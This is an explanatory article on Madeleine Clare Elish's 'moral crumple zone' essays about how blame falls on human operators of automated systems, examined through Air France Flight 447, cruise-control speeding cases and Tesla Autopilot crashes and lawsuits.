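# Madeleine Clare Elish's popular essays on autopilot blame and self-driving liability

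## The two essays and their argument

Madeleine Clare Elish is a cultural anthropologist who studies how people work alongside automated machines and who takes the blame when the machines fail. In 2015 and 2016 she wrote two short pieces on blame for general readers: a commentary for the news site Quartz, written with Tim Hwang, and an essay for the online magazine Slate. Both argue that the person at the controls of an automated vehicle takes more blame for a crash than their control over the vehicle justifies. Both call that person a "moral crumple zone", comparing them to the part of a car (usually the front) that engineers design to fold up in a collision so that the people inside feel less of the force.

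### From white paper to journal article

Elish has a master's degree in comparative media studies from MIT and a doctorate in anthropology from Columbia. When she wrote the essays, she was a researcher at Data & Society, a non-profit institute in New York that studies the social effects of new technology. She and Hwang worked there on the Intelligence and Autonomy Initiative, whose aim, according to Data & Society, was to "reframe debates around the rise of machine intelligence". They also wrote the book *An AI Pattern Language* (2016), based on interviews with people who build AI systems. Hwang and Alex Rosenblat studied the working conditions of Uber and Lyft drivers.

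The argument began in a white paper dated 24 February 2015, *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, in which Elish and Hwang (2015) traced how American courts and regulators had dealt with aircraft autopilots and cruise control when those devices were new. They called the human operator a "liability sponge", a person whose place in a system leads them to soak up legal responsibility for its failures. The phrase "moral crumple zone" is not in the white paper but appears a few months later in Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes*. That essay dates from the summer of 2015, since Elish and Hwang mention that Google had released the accident record of its test cars "earlier this summer".

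Elish presented the idea to an academic audience on 1 April 2016 at We Robot, a conference on robots and the law. The abstract, in University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, contains both phrases side by side. (The acknowledgements of her later journal article date the talk to 2015, which looks like a mistake.) The paper, *Moral Crumple Zones* (2016), went online two days after the talk. Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016) followed on 16 June. The finished scholarly version, Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), appeared in a journal of science and technology studies almost three years later. Readers of Quartz therefore encountered the metaphor well before most scholars did, and before Elish had worked out its limits.

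### The steps of the argument

The metaphor rests on a principle of fairness. Near the start of their Quartz essay, Elish and Hwang write that, traditionally, the more control you have over something, the more responsible you are for it. They object that automation breaks this link.

In a partly automated car, nobody has full control. The driver controls some things, the software controls others, and the engineers who wrote the software decided in advance how it would behave. Many designers respond to the worry this causes by keeping a "human in the loop", a person who must approve or supervise what the machine does, even if approving only means pressing a button.

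Blame does not spread in the same way. Elish and Hwang hold that people still look for an individual to blame, both in law and in everyday intuition. Their best evidence is a federal aviation rule that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft's operation, even when software is flying it.

That person is also poorly placed to help, because people are bad at suddenly taking over from a machine that has been doing the work. Engineers call this the handoff problem. The more reliable the machine is, the less practice its supervisor gets, so the supervisor's skills are weakest when the machine finally fails. Elish calls this the automation paradox. Her main illustration in both essays is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the startled pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they rarely met.

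In Slate, Elish also describes a double standard in which the culture regards automation as safer than people until something goes wrong, and then regards people as safer. As examples of the trust in automation, she cites a 1916 New York Times article announcing that a new autopilot made airships "foolproof" and an aviation expert's 1986 promise that the Airbus A320 would protect its passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". If the public believes such claims, it can only attribute a crash to the pilot.

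Put together, these claims yield the conclusion: the operator absorbs the blame, and the machine keeps its good name.

The claim about law is the weakest of them. In *When your driverless car crashes, who will be responsible?*, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, distinguishes criminal liability, which decides who is convicted, from "quasi-criminal" matters such as speeding tickets, and from civil liability, which decides who pays for the harm. Neither essay makes these distinctions. Smith adds that liability is seldom all-or-nothing: "Just because one actor is liable doesn't mean that another actor isn't." American civil courts commonly apply comparative fault, a rule that divides responsibility for a harm among several parties by percentage, rather than looking for a single culprit.

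The white paper's cases are mixed, too. Elish and Hwang describe a passenger who was hurt when a faulty autopilot threw an airliner into a sudden manoeuvre. An appeals court required the airline to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. In another case, a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a jet, and the court blamed its pilot for *not* switching the autopilot on. The autopilot maker Bendix escaped liability for an unguarded switch because its manual had warned about it, but an aircraft manufacturer lost a case where there was good evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned. Aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs now very rarely win against autopilot makers, which supports the view that the technology receives too little blame. But the usual defendant in the early cases was the airline. Companies often bore the financial liability, while individual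 pilots mostly risked their reputations. The essays don't distinguish between these two kinds of loss.

One can also question the principle of fairness itself. Some roles carry responsibility however much control the holder has at a given moment. This is useful in practice because when one named person has the final say, everybody in the cockpit knows who must act. Elish and Hwang partly concede the point in the white paper, where they call it reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines cannot answer to society, but they object to holding only the nearest human accountable.

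### Milton Packin's cruise control

The Quartz essay opens with the case of Milton Packin, who was ticketed for speeding and told a New Jersey court in 1969 that the cruise control had been driving his car. The judges rejected this defense. Elish and Hwang treat this as the easy case, in which control and responsibility still matched. Packin could turn the device on and set its speed, so it made sense to hold him responsible for what it did.

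Elish and Hwang leave out a claimed malfunction that makes *State v. Packin* (Superior Court of New Jersey, 1969) a harder case than their account suggests. Packin testified that a mechanic had repaired the cruise control early that morning, that he then set it at 50 miles per hour, the speed limit, and did not look at the speedometer again, and that the car "took off". Police radar clocked it, and the court convicted him of driving at 69. Elish and Hwang also end their quotation from the judge one clause too soon. In the same sentence, he goes on to say that the motorist is no less responsible "if the device fails to perform a function" which the law requires of him.

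If Packin was telling the truth, he had chosen a lawful speed and the device did not hold it. That fits the pattern of the essays' later examples: the machine failed, the person supervising it was not watching, and the court faulted the person.

The New Jersey judges ruled against Packin because he could override the device, not only because he had chosen to switch it on. They held that speeding requires no intention to speed, and they pointed out that Packin "had but to touch the brake" to disengage the device and slow down. They distinguished an earlier Minnesota case in which a driver's brakes had failed without warning, because that driver had no opportunity to correct the problem.

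Eight years later a Kansas court went further. The defendant in Court of Appeals of Kansas' *State v. Baker* (1977) was doing 77 in a 55 zone, and offered to prove that his cruise control had stuck in the "accelerate" position. He had hit the off button and the coast button and tapped the brakes, without immediate success. The remedy that the New Jersey judges thought so simple had, on this account, not worked at first. The court upheld the conviction anyway. It said that brakes and throttle are essential parts of a car, whereas cruise control is something to which the driver has "voluntarily delegated partial control". Here the choice to switch on did most of the work, although the judges also noted that Baker had managed to stop when the police told him to. (The penalty was ten dollars and costs. In the white paper Elish and Hwang report Baker as arguing that he had not intended to speed;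 in fact he conceded that intention was irrelevant and argued that the speeding was not a voluntary act.)

A driver who switches on an automated system decides whether to run a risk but has very little control over what happens next. With cruise control, that decision may be enough to justify a ticket, because the device manages only speed, the speedometer shows whether it is working properly, and the driver can usually correct a problem by braking. Each of these conditions weakens as the machine takes over more of the driving. Elish and Hwang make the technical part of this point in the white paper, where they say that cruise control holds a state the driver has picked, while an autopilot changes states on its own.

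They also answer the objection that whoever buys or rides in a self-driving car accepts the risk. They reply that consumers cannot judge this risk, because they have none of a pilot's training and learn about the product largely from marketing that stresses its superiority. The manufacturer holds the performance data and can change the design most cheaply. This reply seems good to me for a car that steers itself through traffic, but weak for Packin, who needed only to glance at his speedometer.

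Courts do not always side with the manufacturer. Elish and Hwang note a substantial exception in the Toyota cases over unintended acceleration, in which the company denied negligence but still paid settlements.

### Where Quartz and Slate part ways

The two essays share whole paragraphs, including most of their account of Flight 447, but the Quartz essay criticises designers more sharply. In it, Elish and Hwang write that as long as responsibility can fall on only one side, designers have an incentive to leave the driver "just enough control" for a court to fault the driver every time. Their example is Tesla's then-recent plan to make drivers tap the turn signal before the car carried out a manoeuvre it had planned itself.

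This is a claim about incentives, and Elish and Hwang offer no evidence that any designer acted on them. It also assumes that responsibility is all-or-nothing, which Smith rejects. A legal comment from Stanford CIS (2015) on the same Tesla feature suggests that the trick might not work. Requiring drivers to start a lane change raises legal questions without settling them, and if Tesla claimed that its system could cope without a driver watching the road, it could face significant liability for crashes that a human or a better system would have prevented.

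The Quartz essay is also the only one of the two to consider legal personhood for machines. The law would then treat a sufficiently autonomous system as a person, much as it treats a corporation, so that the system could carry insurance and be liable in its own right. Elish and Hwang grant that the idea is less crazy than it sounds and might get money to victims quickly, but they object that it would let designers escape responsibility for their own choices. The objection has force, because a machine with legal personality would be one more buffer between the injured and the people who built it. It would have less force if the law also kept the designers liable, a possibility Elish and Hwang do not discuss. In their earlier white paper, they argued more firmly that a computational agent is an extension of its engineers and should not be seen as an individual.

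Elish had dropped both personhood and the incentive claim by the time she wrote the Slate essay. Her wording also no longer implies intent. In Quartz the human becomes a component "intended to bear the brunt" of the penalties, while in Slate the human simply "bears the brunt". The Slate essay adds an account of who benefits. Elish writes that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while the moral crumple zone protects "the integrity of the technological system". This is why she says that the metaphor "isn't just about scapegoating". Someone has to pick a scapegoat, but a moral crumple zone can form without anyone intending it, from a rule about pilots, a warning in a manual and a habit of trusting machines.

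The Slate essay also cites a May 2016 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver assistance system (software that steers, brakes or accelerates while the driver must keep watching the road). This example moves the argument from trained pilots to ordinary car owners.

Neither essay offers a rule for dividing responsibility, so neither can be used to work out the driver's share in a given crash. The Quartz essay closes with the question of how to apply responsibility fairly, and the Slate essay closes with a call for designers, manufacturers and regulators to pay attention to the human in the system.

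### What the scholarly versions add

In their white paper, Elish and Hwang thought a legal crisis over driverless cars "unlikely" because courts had fitted autopilots and cruise control into existing law without much trouble, by leaving responsibility with the operator. They expected the same to happen with cars. If a vehicle performed exactly as designed, a court would find no "defect", even if the vehicle did something its owner could not have foreseen.

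Their remedy was to make manufacturers strictly liable in such cases, without proof of fault, unless they disclosed how the system makes its decisions and gave the user adequate guidance and controls for when it fails. They also suggested that states might create a special tier of driver training and take it into account when assessing liability. The scheme sets no percentages, but it makes the manufacturer liable by default and specifies how it can avoid strict liability. The essays include none of this proposal. One weakness of the scheme is that a manufacturer could disclose a great deal and still leave the driver no better able to take over in two seconds.

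The 2019 article narrows the thesis in a different way. Elish says that her subject is "cultural perceptions of blame and responsibility", particularly in America, and not legal liability. Headlines and public statements after an accident are therefore more direct evidence on her claim than a court's award of damages. She thinks perceived blame and legal liability are connected, since press coverage may shape official findings, and people who believe themselves at fault may never use their legal rights. Both effects are plausible, but the article does not measure either.

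Elish also acknowledges that some automated systems produce no moral crumple zone. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. When a technician typed a certain sequence of commands quickly, the machine released radiation but displayed an error suggesting that it had not, so the technician would deliver another dose. The technicians did not take the blame. The New York Times used the phrase "Computer Mistake" in a headline, and lawsuits were filed against the manufacturer.

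Elish gives several reasons for the difference. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, so there was no rush to explain a new disaster. The technicians' only sign of trouble was patients complaining of pain. The Therac-25 also malfunctioned, whereas the autopilot of Flight 447 disconnected as designed. A moral crumple zone is therefore most likely where an accident is sudden and famous, the operator had at least some warning, and the machine worked as designed. These conditions are based on so few cases that they are closer to hypotheses than findings, but they make the idea much easier to test than it was in 2016.

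### How the argument reached the public

The earliest documented response to the Slate essay appeared the same day. In *Why blame humans?*, a post on the University of Waterloo's website, Shelley (2016) summarised the argument with approval and gave a reply manufacturers might make, that putting imperfect automation on the road sooner may cause a few crashes now but prevent many more later. Shelley added that Google had removed the moral crumple zone by building a car with no pedals or steering wheel. This design addresses the unfairness to the driver but, as Shelley noted, leaves open how to divide the blame among everyone else.

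An online casebook on the ethics and governance of AI lists Elish and Hwang's Quartz essay as optional reading. A casebook on the same subject for autumn 2020 lists Elish's journal article.

Most of the wider attention went to that article. Naughton (2019), in *When new technology goes badly wrong, humans carry the can*, introduced the idea to newspaper readers in March 2019 as the finding of "a new study". Two months later, MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) also reported the article and quoted Elish asking who bears the risk of technology companies' experiments. The magazine's summary went further than its source by saying that human operators absorb "all legal and moral responsibility" however small their part, and it did not mention the Therac-25 or Elish's statement that legal liability was not her subject.

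By 2022 the phrase had become a ready-made explanation. *Human drivers should not be responsible for accidents caused by autonomous vehicles* (BBC Science Focus, 2022) described a classroom exercise based on the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Students had to blame either Uber or the safety driver, whom Uber employed to sit in the car and take over if it erred. The writer gave them hints about the limits of human attention and did not tell them that the driver had been watching a programme on her phone. About half still blamed the driver, and the writer credited Elish with the explanation.

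## Air France Flight 447

Air France Flight 447 is the main example in both essays. It left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 and crashed into the Atlantic less than four hours later, killing all 228 people on board. The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French bureau that investigates air accidents. Its investigators waited almost two years for the flight recorders, which lay with the wreckage on the seabed at a depth of 3,900 metres.

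### From cruise to stall

The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was flying on autopilot at about 35,000 feet. At around 2:00 UTC the captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls without saying clearly which of them was standing in for him. The one flying was 32 and had less than half his colleague's flying hours.

Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected. The left-hand display showed a false drop in speed from about 275 knots to 60.

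The bad readings also changed how the aircraft responded to its pilots. An A330 is "fly-by-wire", meaning the pilot moves a small stick and computers turn the movement into commands to the control surfaces. In the usual mode, normal law, the computers override any command that would make the aircraft stall. This protection depends on valid sensor readings. When the airspeed readings disagreed, the system switched to alternate law, a mode without that protection.

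A wing stalls and loses lift when it meets the air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack). Pilots correct this by lowering the nose, but the pilot flying raised it to 11 degrees within seconds, and the aircraft began to climb. His colleague said "we've lost the speeds," though the left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The colleague asked him several times to descend, and he eased the nose down, but not enough to stop the climb.

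At 2:10:51, with the angle of attack at about 6 degrees, a stall warning began and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and pulled the nose up again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, at an angle of attack of 16 degrees, and then started to fall. Neither co-pilot mentioned the warning.

The captain came back at about 2:11:42. Within seconds the warning stopped, although the stall was getting worse: the angle of attack had passed 40 degrees and the aircraft was losing about 10,000 feet a minute. By design, the computers discard the angle of attack when the measured speed is below 60 knots, and without a valid angle there is no warning. When the pilot flying lowered the nose about half a minute later, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The correct action now set off the alarm. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, 4 minutes and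 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, with its nose still pointing 16 degrees up. (Elish's 2019 article puts the icing about an hour and a half into the flight. In fact it came after more than three and a half hours.)

The misleading alarm may help explain why the pilots never recovered from the stall, but it can't explain how they got into it, because the first long warning worked correctly and sounded for most of a minute.

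### Why both essays rely on it

Quartz calls the crash the "classic example" of a moral crumple zone and Slate calls it the "clearest". It fits almost every part of the argument, starting with a sensor fault that Airbus and Air France already knew about. They had decided to replace this model of pitot tube, and the first aircraft received the new one on 30 May 2009, the day before Flight 447 took off. The European regulator, EASA, had studied earlier icing incidents and chosen not to require the change. According to BEA, the old tubes exceeded the certification standards, so the standards were weak as well as the part.

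The pilots also had little practice at what they suddenly had to do. Elish and Hwang attribute this to the automation paradox, in which skills fade for lack of use. The investigators' findings point to a slightly different explanation, that the pilots had never been taught some of the skills they needed. The pilot flying had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in February 2009, but neither co-pilot had trained for it at high altitude, or for flying by hand there. The difference matters for blame because an airline chooses what to teach its pilots.

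Elish also cites the American rule on the pilot in command, 14 CFR 91.3. Her journal article quotes it more fully, including the part that makes the pilot the "final authority" on the aircraft's operation. The rule is reasonable evidence of how people in aviation think about responsibility. But it is little help in determining who would answer for this crash, because Flight 447 was a French aircraft over international waters and its captain was resting when the trouble began.

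The 1986 promise about "dumb moves" concerned the A330's predecessor, the A320. The newspaper article Elish quotes also said engineers could program the computers so that the aircraft "flies safely at all times". In normal law the promise was roughly true, at least for stalls. On Flight 447 stall protection was lost along with the speed readings, just when a frightened pilot was most likely to make a bad move. Elish is right that the article did not allow for this possibility.

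But neither essay squarely addresses the difficulty that the pilots' controls worked. The BEA found that the control surfaces followed the pilots' inputs throughout and that the engines always responded. In a mechanical sense, the crew had more control after 2:10:05 than before. If blame should follow control, one could argue that the pilots deserved much of it.

Elish gives her best answer in the Slate essay, where she writes that automation changes "the very kind of control" a person can exercise. Being able to move the controls is of limited use to a pilot who doesn't know what the aircraft is doing. The investigators' findings support this point. The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but no message on the cockpit display made this clear. The aircraft did not show its pilots the angle of attack. The crossbars that guide a pilot's steering disappeared and came back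 several times, and may have suggested to the crew that their inputs were right.

Still, the crew had some information. The second co-pilot noticed within eleven seconds that the airspeed readings were gone, and BEA judged that his calls to descend, though imprecise, were enough to manage the situation in the short term.

### What the investigators found and what the press reported

Both essays say that news coverage of the accident report emphasized the pilots' errors. According to the Quartz essay, reporters mentioned other factors "almost as a footnote"; in Slate a year later, Elish wrote only that reporters "sometimes" explained those factors. Both essays also say that reporters at the time did not mention that automation may have contributed to the errors, a possibility that a later Vanity Fair article brought to public attention.

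The BEA report describes the accident in two ways. It first gives a sequence of six events, of which one is the loss of reliable speed readings and the other five are things the crew did or failed to do. It then attributes these events to background factors, including the missing high-altitude training, the lack of a clear display of the speed fault, a stall warning that crews had seldom heard in training, and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents. BEA states at the outset that it does not apportion blame, but a news story based on the report could focus on the pilots or on the system, depending on whether the reporter summarised the six events or the background factors.

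Another passage in the report fits Elish's argument better than the phrase she and Hwang quote, that the pilots lost "cognitive control of the situation". In its conclusions, BEA criticises the safety model behind the whole procedure, which assumes that a crew can always steady the aircraft at first and then diagnose the fault quickly. If surprise leaves the crew unable to do either, the planned response fails. This is close to a technical statement of Elish's point about people who must take over from machines.

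Elish's evidence about the press is thin. In the 2019 article, she quotes one CNN report, which she calls typical, and says that American outlets "headlined the role of the pilots". She does not count headlines or explain how she chose the example. The CNN passage is also nearly a paraphrase of the investigators' conclusions, including the loss of "cognitive control", so if it overemphasized the crew's role, that emphasis came partly from the official report. But CNN did choose the order in which it presented the facts. The passage mentions the blocked sensors, but Elish notes that only the second half of the story explained that Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun to replace the parts.

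Some coverage did not fit the essays' description. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), published the same day as the report, listed the blocked sensors first among the causes, followed by the pilots' inputs. Flying's *The Final Chapter* said that almost all the events behind the crash had to do with "crew training and expectations", which points to the people who train crews as well as to the crews. Both are specialist publications, so they are weak evidence of what the general public read. The essays' claim about the press may well be true, but nobody has shown it by counting articles.

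The timing also fits the theory poorly, since Elish expects moral crumple zones to form before investigators have established the causes. The CNN story she quotes came out three years after the crash and reported the results of a full investigation.

### Acquittal and conviction

According to the Paris Court of Appeal's summary of its ruling (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), French investigating judges dismissed the criminal case against Airbus and Air France on 29 August 2019. In May 2021 a chamber of the appeal court overruled them and sent both companies to trial for involuntary manslaughter. The trial court acquitted them on 17 April 2023, and the prosecution appealed ten days later, although it had asked for the charges to be dropped. After hearings in the autumn of 2025, the Court of Appeal convicted both companies on 21 May 2026 and fined each of them €225,000, the maximum.

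The two courts disagreed mainly about causation. As Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports, the trial judges accepted that the companies had made some careless errors but found "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash. The appeal judges found that every fault had certainly contributed to the deaths, though indirectly.

In Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues*, a list of the faults they upheld, four belong to Airbus:

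- It did not give crews a cockpit message explaining the origin of the failure in its first seconds, which the court thought would have allowed them to react properly.
- It had not introduced a stall-recovery procedure before the accident. Experts told the court that the aircraft could still have recovered at 35,000 feet.
- It underrated the loss of airspeed readings, classing it as "major" when the next category, "dangerous", would have made it possible to ground the aircraft.
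- It was slow to tell airlines what it knew about icing at high altitude, which delayed decisions on training.

The other two are Air France's. Its training did not prepare pilots for the situation they faced, and it gave too little weight to reports from its own crews, who had repeatedly encountered the same icing problem in 2008 and 2009.

Airbus had argued that only the pilots' errors caused the crash, and that these errors broke the chain of causes leading back to the manufacturer. The court found that the case file did not support this analysis. According to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026), the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the trial court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". She said that the pilots had done as much as their abilities allowed and that "nothing can be held against them".

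### Whose blame, and for how long

The ruling strongly supports the essays' view that the people in the cockpit shared control with others far away. The faults the court listed are decisions about displays, procedures, warnings and training, made by people at desks months or years earlier. The Airbus defence is also better evidence of a moral crumple zone than anything Elish and Hwang had in 2015. A news story may lead with the pilots because the official report does, whereas a manufacturer stands to gain from blaming only the pilots. *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), by the French airline pilots' union SNPL, calls it unacceptable to make the pilots alone bear responsibility. The union, which had joined the case as a civil party, has an interest of its own.

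The ruling fits less well with the idea that people, and the law, look for an individual to blame, because the court convicted two companies and cleared the individuals. France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a Paris court also convicted another airline, Swiftair, of manslaughter over a 2014 crash that killed 116 people. But the pilots of Flight 447 were dead, so no prosecutor could charge them, and it is hard to know how the court would have treated a pilot who had survived.

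The court also did not divide the blame as the essays' own principle seems to require. It held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", in the words Dawn reports, but left open that the pilots may have made errors. If responsibility should be in proportion to control, a crew with working controls and a stall warning sounding would presumably keep some share. The criminal court had to decide whether each company was guilty, and it assigned no percentages of blame.

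The conviction came almost seventeen years after the crash. That delay matters a good deal for Elish's later version of the thesis, which is about public perceptions. Danièle Lamy, the president of the victims' association, said that the dead pilots had been "rehabilitated", which implies that their reputations had suffered for years. The emphasis on the pilots persists. *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), a Reuters story in Insurance Journal, describes the BEA report as focusing "mainly on the actions of pilots" and does not mention its findings on training or cockpit displays. It also points out that either company earns the amount of the fine in a few minutes, so any real penalty is to their reputations.

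Both companies have appealed to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court. Airbus (2026) objected that the ruling contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecution's own earlier submissions. Its lawyer, Simon Ndiaye, said that the decision had nothing to do with "justice, the law, or safety". Air France said that two earlier decisions had ruled out its criminal liability. According to the aviation magazine Airways, the court will check whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly, without re-examining the facts, and can uphold the conviction, annul it or send the case back for another trial. No decision had been reported by early December 2026.

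## Tesla's Autopilot and the driver's share of blame

In the Slate essay, Elish argues that drivers who use Tesla's Autopilot are ending up in the same position as the pilots of Air France Flight 447. She bases this argument on a single crash. Air France trained its pilots, however incompletely, whereas Tesla's customers get an owner's manual.

### The van in the left lane

The Drive's *Watch Yet Another Tesla Model S Crash While on Autopilot* describes a crash on 19 May 2016, apparently in Switzerland. A Fiat work van had stopped in the left lane with its hazard lights on. A Model S was approaching in heavy traffic, with Autopilot matching its speed to the car in front. When that car swerved around the van, the Tesla sped up and hit the van.

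The driver, Chris Thomann, posted his dashcam video online. In *Another Driver Blames Tesla For Autopilot Crash*, Reisinger (2016) reported his complaints that the car had not braked as it normally did, that the collision warning came far too late, and that Tesla Europe would tell him only that "all systems worked as expected". Thomann also accepted some of the blame, writing "My bad". He wrote that he could have reacted sooner, but "when the car slows down correctly 1,000 times ...".

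According to Slate, the driver did nothing, but Thomann said he did brake, too late. The difference matters because Elish uses the crash to show that people are poorly suited to taking control at the last minute. Thomann's problem seems to have come earlier. According to Electrek, he saw the van coming but trusted the system. He had some time to act and spent it waiting for the car to brake. This still supports an argument similar to Elish's, since he had learned from the car's good record to wait.

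Elish writes that Tesla responded to such crashes by saying it had warned drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. She quotes its chief executive, Elon Musk, saying that an earlier version of the steering software was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off", and then that drivers must keep their hands on. The first half of that statement undercuts the second. The instruction also wouldn't have helped Thomann much, because he needed to brake.

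The owner's manual was more useful, warning that the system might not brake for a stationary vehicle, especially above 50 miles per hour when the car ahead moves out of the way. That is almost exactly what happened. Tesla could fairly say it had told its customers, but the warning also shows that Tesla knew about this failure and relied on drivers to catch it.

Press coverage was mixed. Business Insider blamed the driver in its headline, *A Tesla driver crashed while in Autopilot after ignoring obvious signs*, while Reisinger's headline led with the driver's complaint against Tesla.

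### The first death

Elish's essay appeared two weeks before Tesla disclosed, on 30 June 2016, that a driver using Autopilot had died. On 7 May, Joshua Brown's Model S had hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. The car was travelling at 74 miles per hour and did not brake.

*We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the blame shifted. The Florida Highway Patrol first blamed the truck driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration then concluded that Brown was also at fault, because he would have seen the truck if he had been looking. A rumour spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence of this.

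The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, opened its own inquiry after learning of NHTSA's. The car's data showed that Brown had used Autopilot for all but two and a half minutes of a 40-minute journey. His hands were off the wheel for 37 minutes. He touched it eight times in response to warnings, once after a gap of six minutes.

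In September 2017 the board concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting Brown disengage from driving for so long and use the system in ways Tesla warned against. The board came close to Elish's position by considering what had made Brown's inattention so easy, but it still treated that inattention as a real cause of the crash.

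### Benavides v. Tesla

The full title of the Quartz essay warns owners that they could still be the one sued when their self-driving car crashes. The best test of that warning so far is a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Both had been standing beside the SUV.

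They or their families sued McGee, as the title predicts, and he settled. They also sued Tesla, and that case went to trial in Miami. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that no driver assistance system could have prevented the crash. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, the plaintiffs called the name "Autopilot" misleading and alleged two main design defects: Tesla let drivers use the system on roads it was not designed for and did too little to make sure they were paying attention.

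In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's part of the compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, for a total of $42.6 million. If that is 33% of the total loss, the whole is about $129 million. Tesla does not owe McGee's share, the remaining $86.5 million or so. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to $242.6 million.

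The driver took most of the blame, and the company was ordered to pay a very large sum. The percentages look like what Elish and Hwang expected, but they do not show that McGee's share was too high. Two thirds may be about right, because he was looking for a phone on the floor of a moving car.

The verdict also depended on who was hurt. Marquette University Law School points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves. In most states, comparative fault rules give nothing to a person who bears most of the fault for their own injury. If a driver had suffered $10 million of harm and a jury again put 67 percent of the fault on the driver and 33 percent on Tesla, Tesla would owe $3.3 million in states that simply divide the loss, but nothing in most states. A jury that blames the driver slightly too much can therefore eliminate the manufacturer's liability. Neither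 essay mentions this effect, although it is the strongest legal support for their argument.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla had objected that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Tesla's appeal is pending before the federal court of appeals for the Eleventh Circuit.

Four business groups filed a brief on Tesla's side in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) stresses a fact that makes the driver look worse: McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's driver assistance. The brief says the plaintiffs faulted the car for lacking three things:

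- software that would block Autopilot in places like the crash site;
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road;
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

The groups argue that none of these was standard in 2019, and Florida law judges a product by the state of the art when it was made. Braking for objects outside the lane could also make cars stop for phantom hazards and cause rear-end collisions. If juries punish a company for adding one safety feature but not others, companies may stop adding any.

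The brief's point about braking seems strong, but its argument about where drivers could use Autopilot is less convincing, since restricting the system to suitable roads would not cause phantom braking. The groups also say ordinary buyers would not have expected such features. But buyers' expectations come partly from a product's name and advertising, which were part of the plaintiffs' complaint.

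Tesla has settled other cases before trial. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reported on 1 July that the company had settled a suit over the death of Johna Story, a 71-year-old who was directing traffic around an earlier accident in Arizona in 2023. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving, the company's more advanced driver assistance system, struck and killed her in blinding sun glare. NHTSA has since stepped up an investigation into whether the system can detect that its cameras are impaired and warn the driver in time. If the warning comes too late, the driver faces the handoff problem of having to take control with too little time to react.

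The second settlement, reached in September, concerned a driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez. He died in 2023 when his Model S, on Autopilot at about 70 miles per hour, hit a fire truck parked across a California motorway. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* that the judge had found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and let claims of fraudulent misrepresentation go forward. That gave his family a way to explain why a driver might trust the car too much. The terms of both settlements are secret, so neither shows how a jury would have divided the fault.

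### When the driver is to blame

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told police that the car had been driving itself. Avila's family sued both him and Tesla within a week, according to Stan (2026) in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*.

But according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving, not Autopilot as early reports said, and had then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 miles per hour when it crashed. The speed limit was 30, as The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* notes, and the driver's phone contained searches about the software being "not aggressive enough". Covering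 Katy reports that prosecutors had charged him with manslaughter on 1 July.

Anyone applying the essays' argument the day after the crash would probably have reached the wrong conclusion. A driver can also blame the machine, as Packin did in 1969, and neither essay explains how to tell a good excuse from a bad one without the car's data. Tesla holds much of that data, and it released its version four days after the crash, before federal investigators confirmed it.

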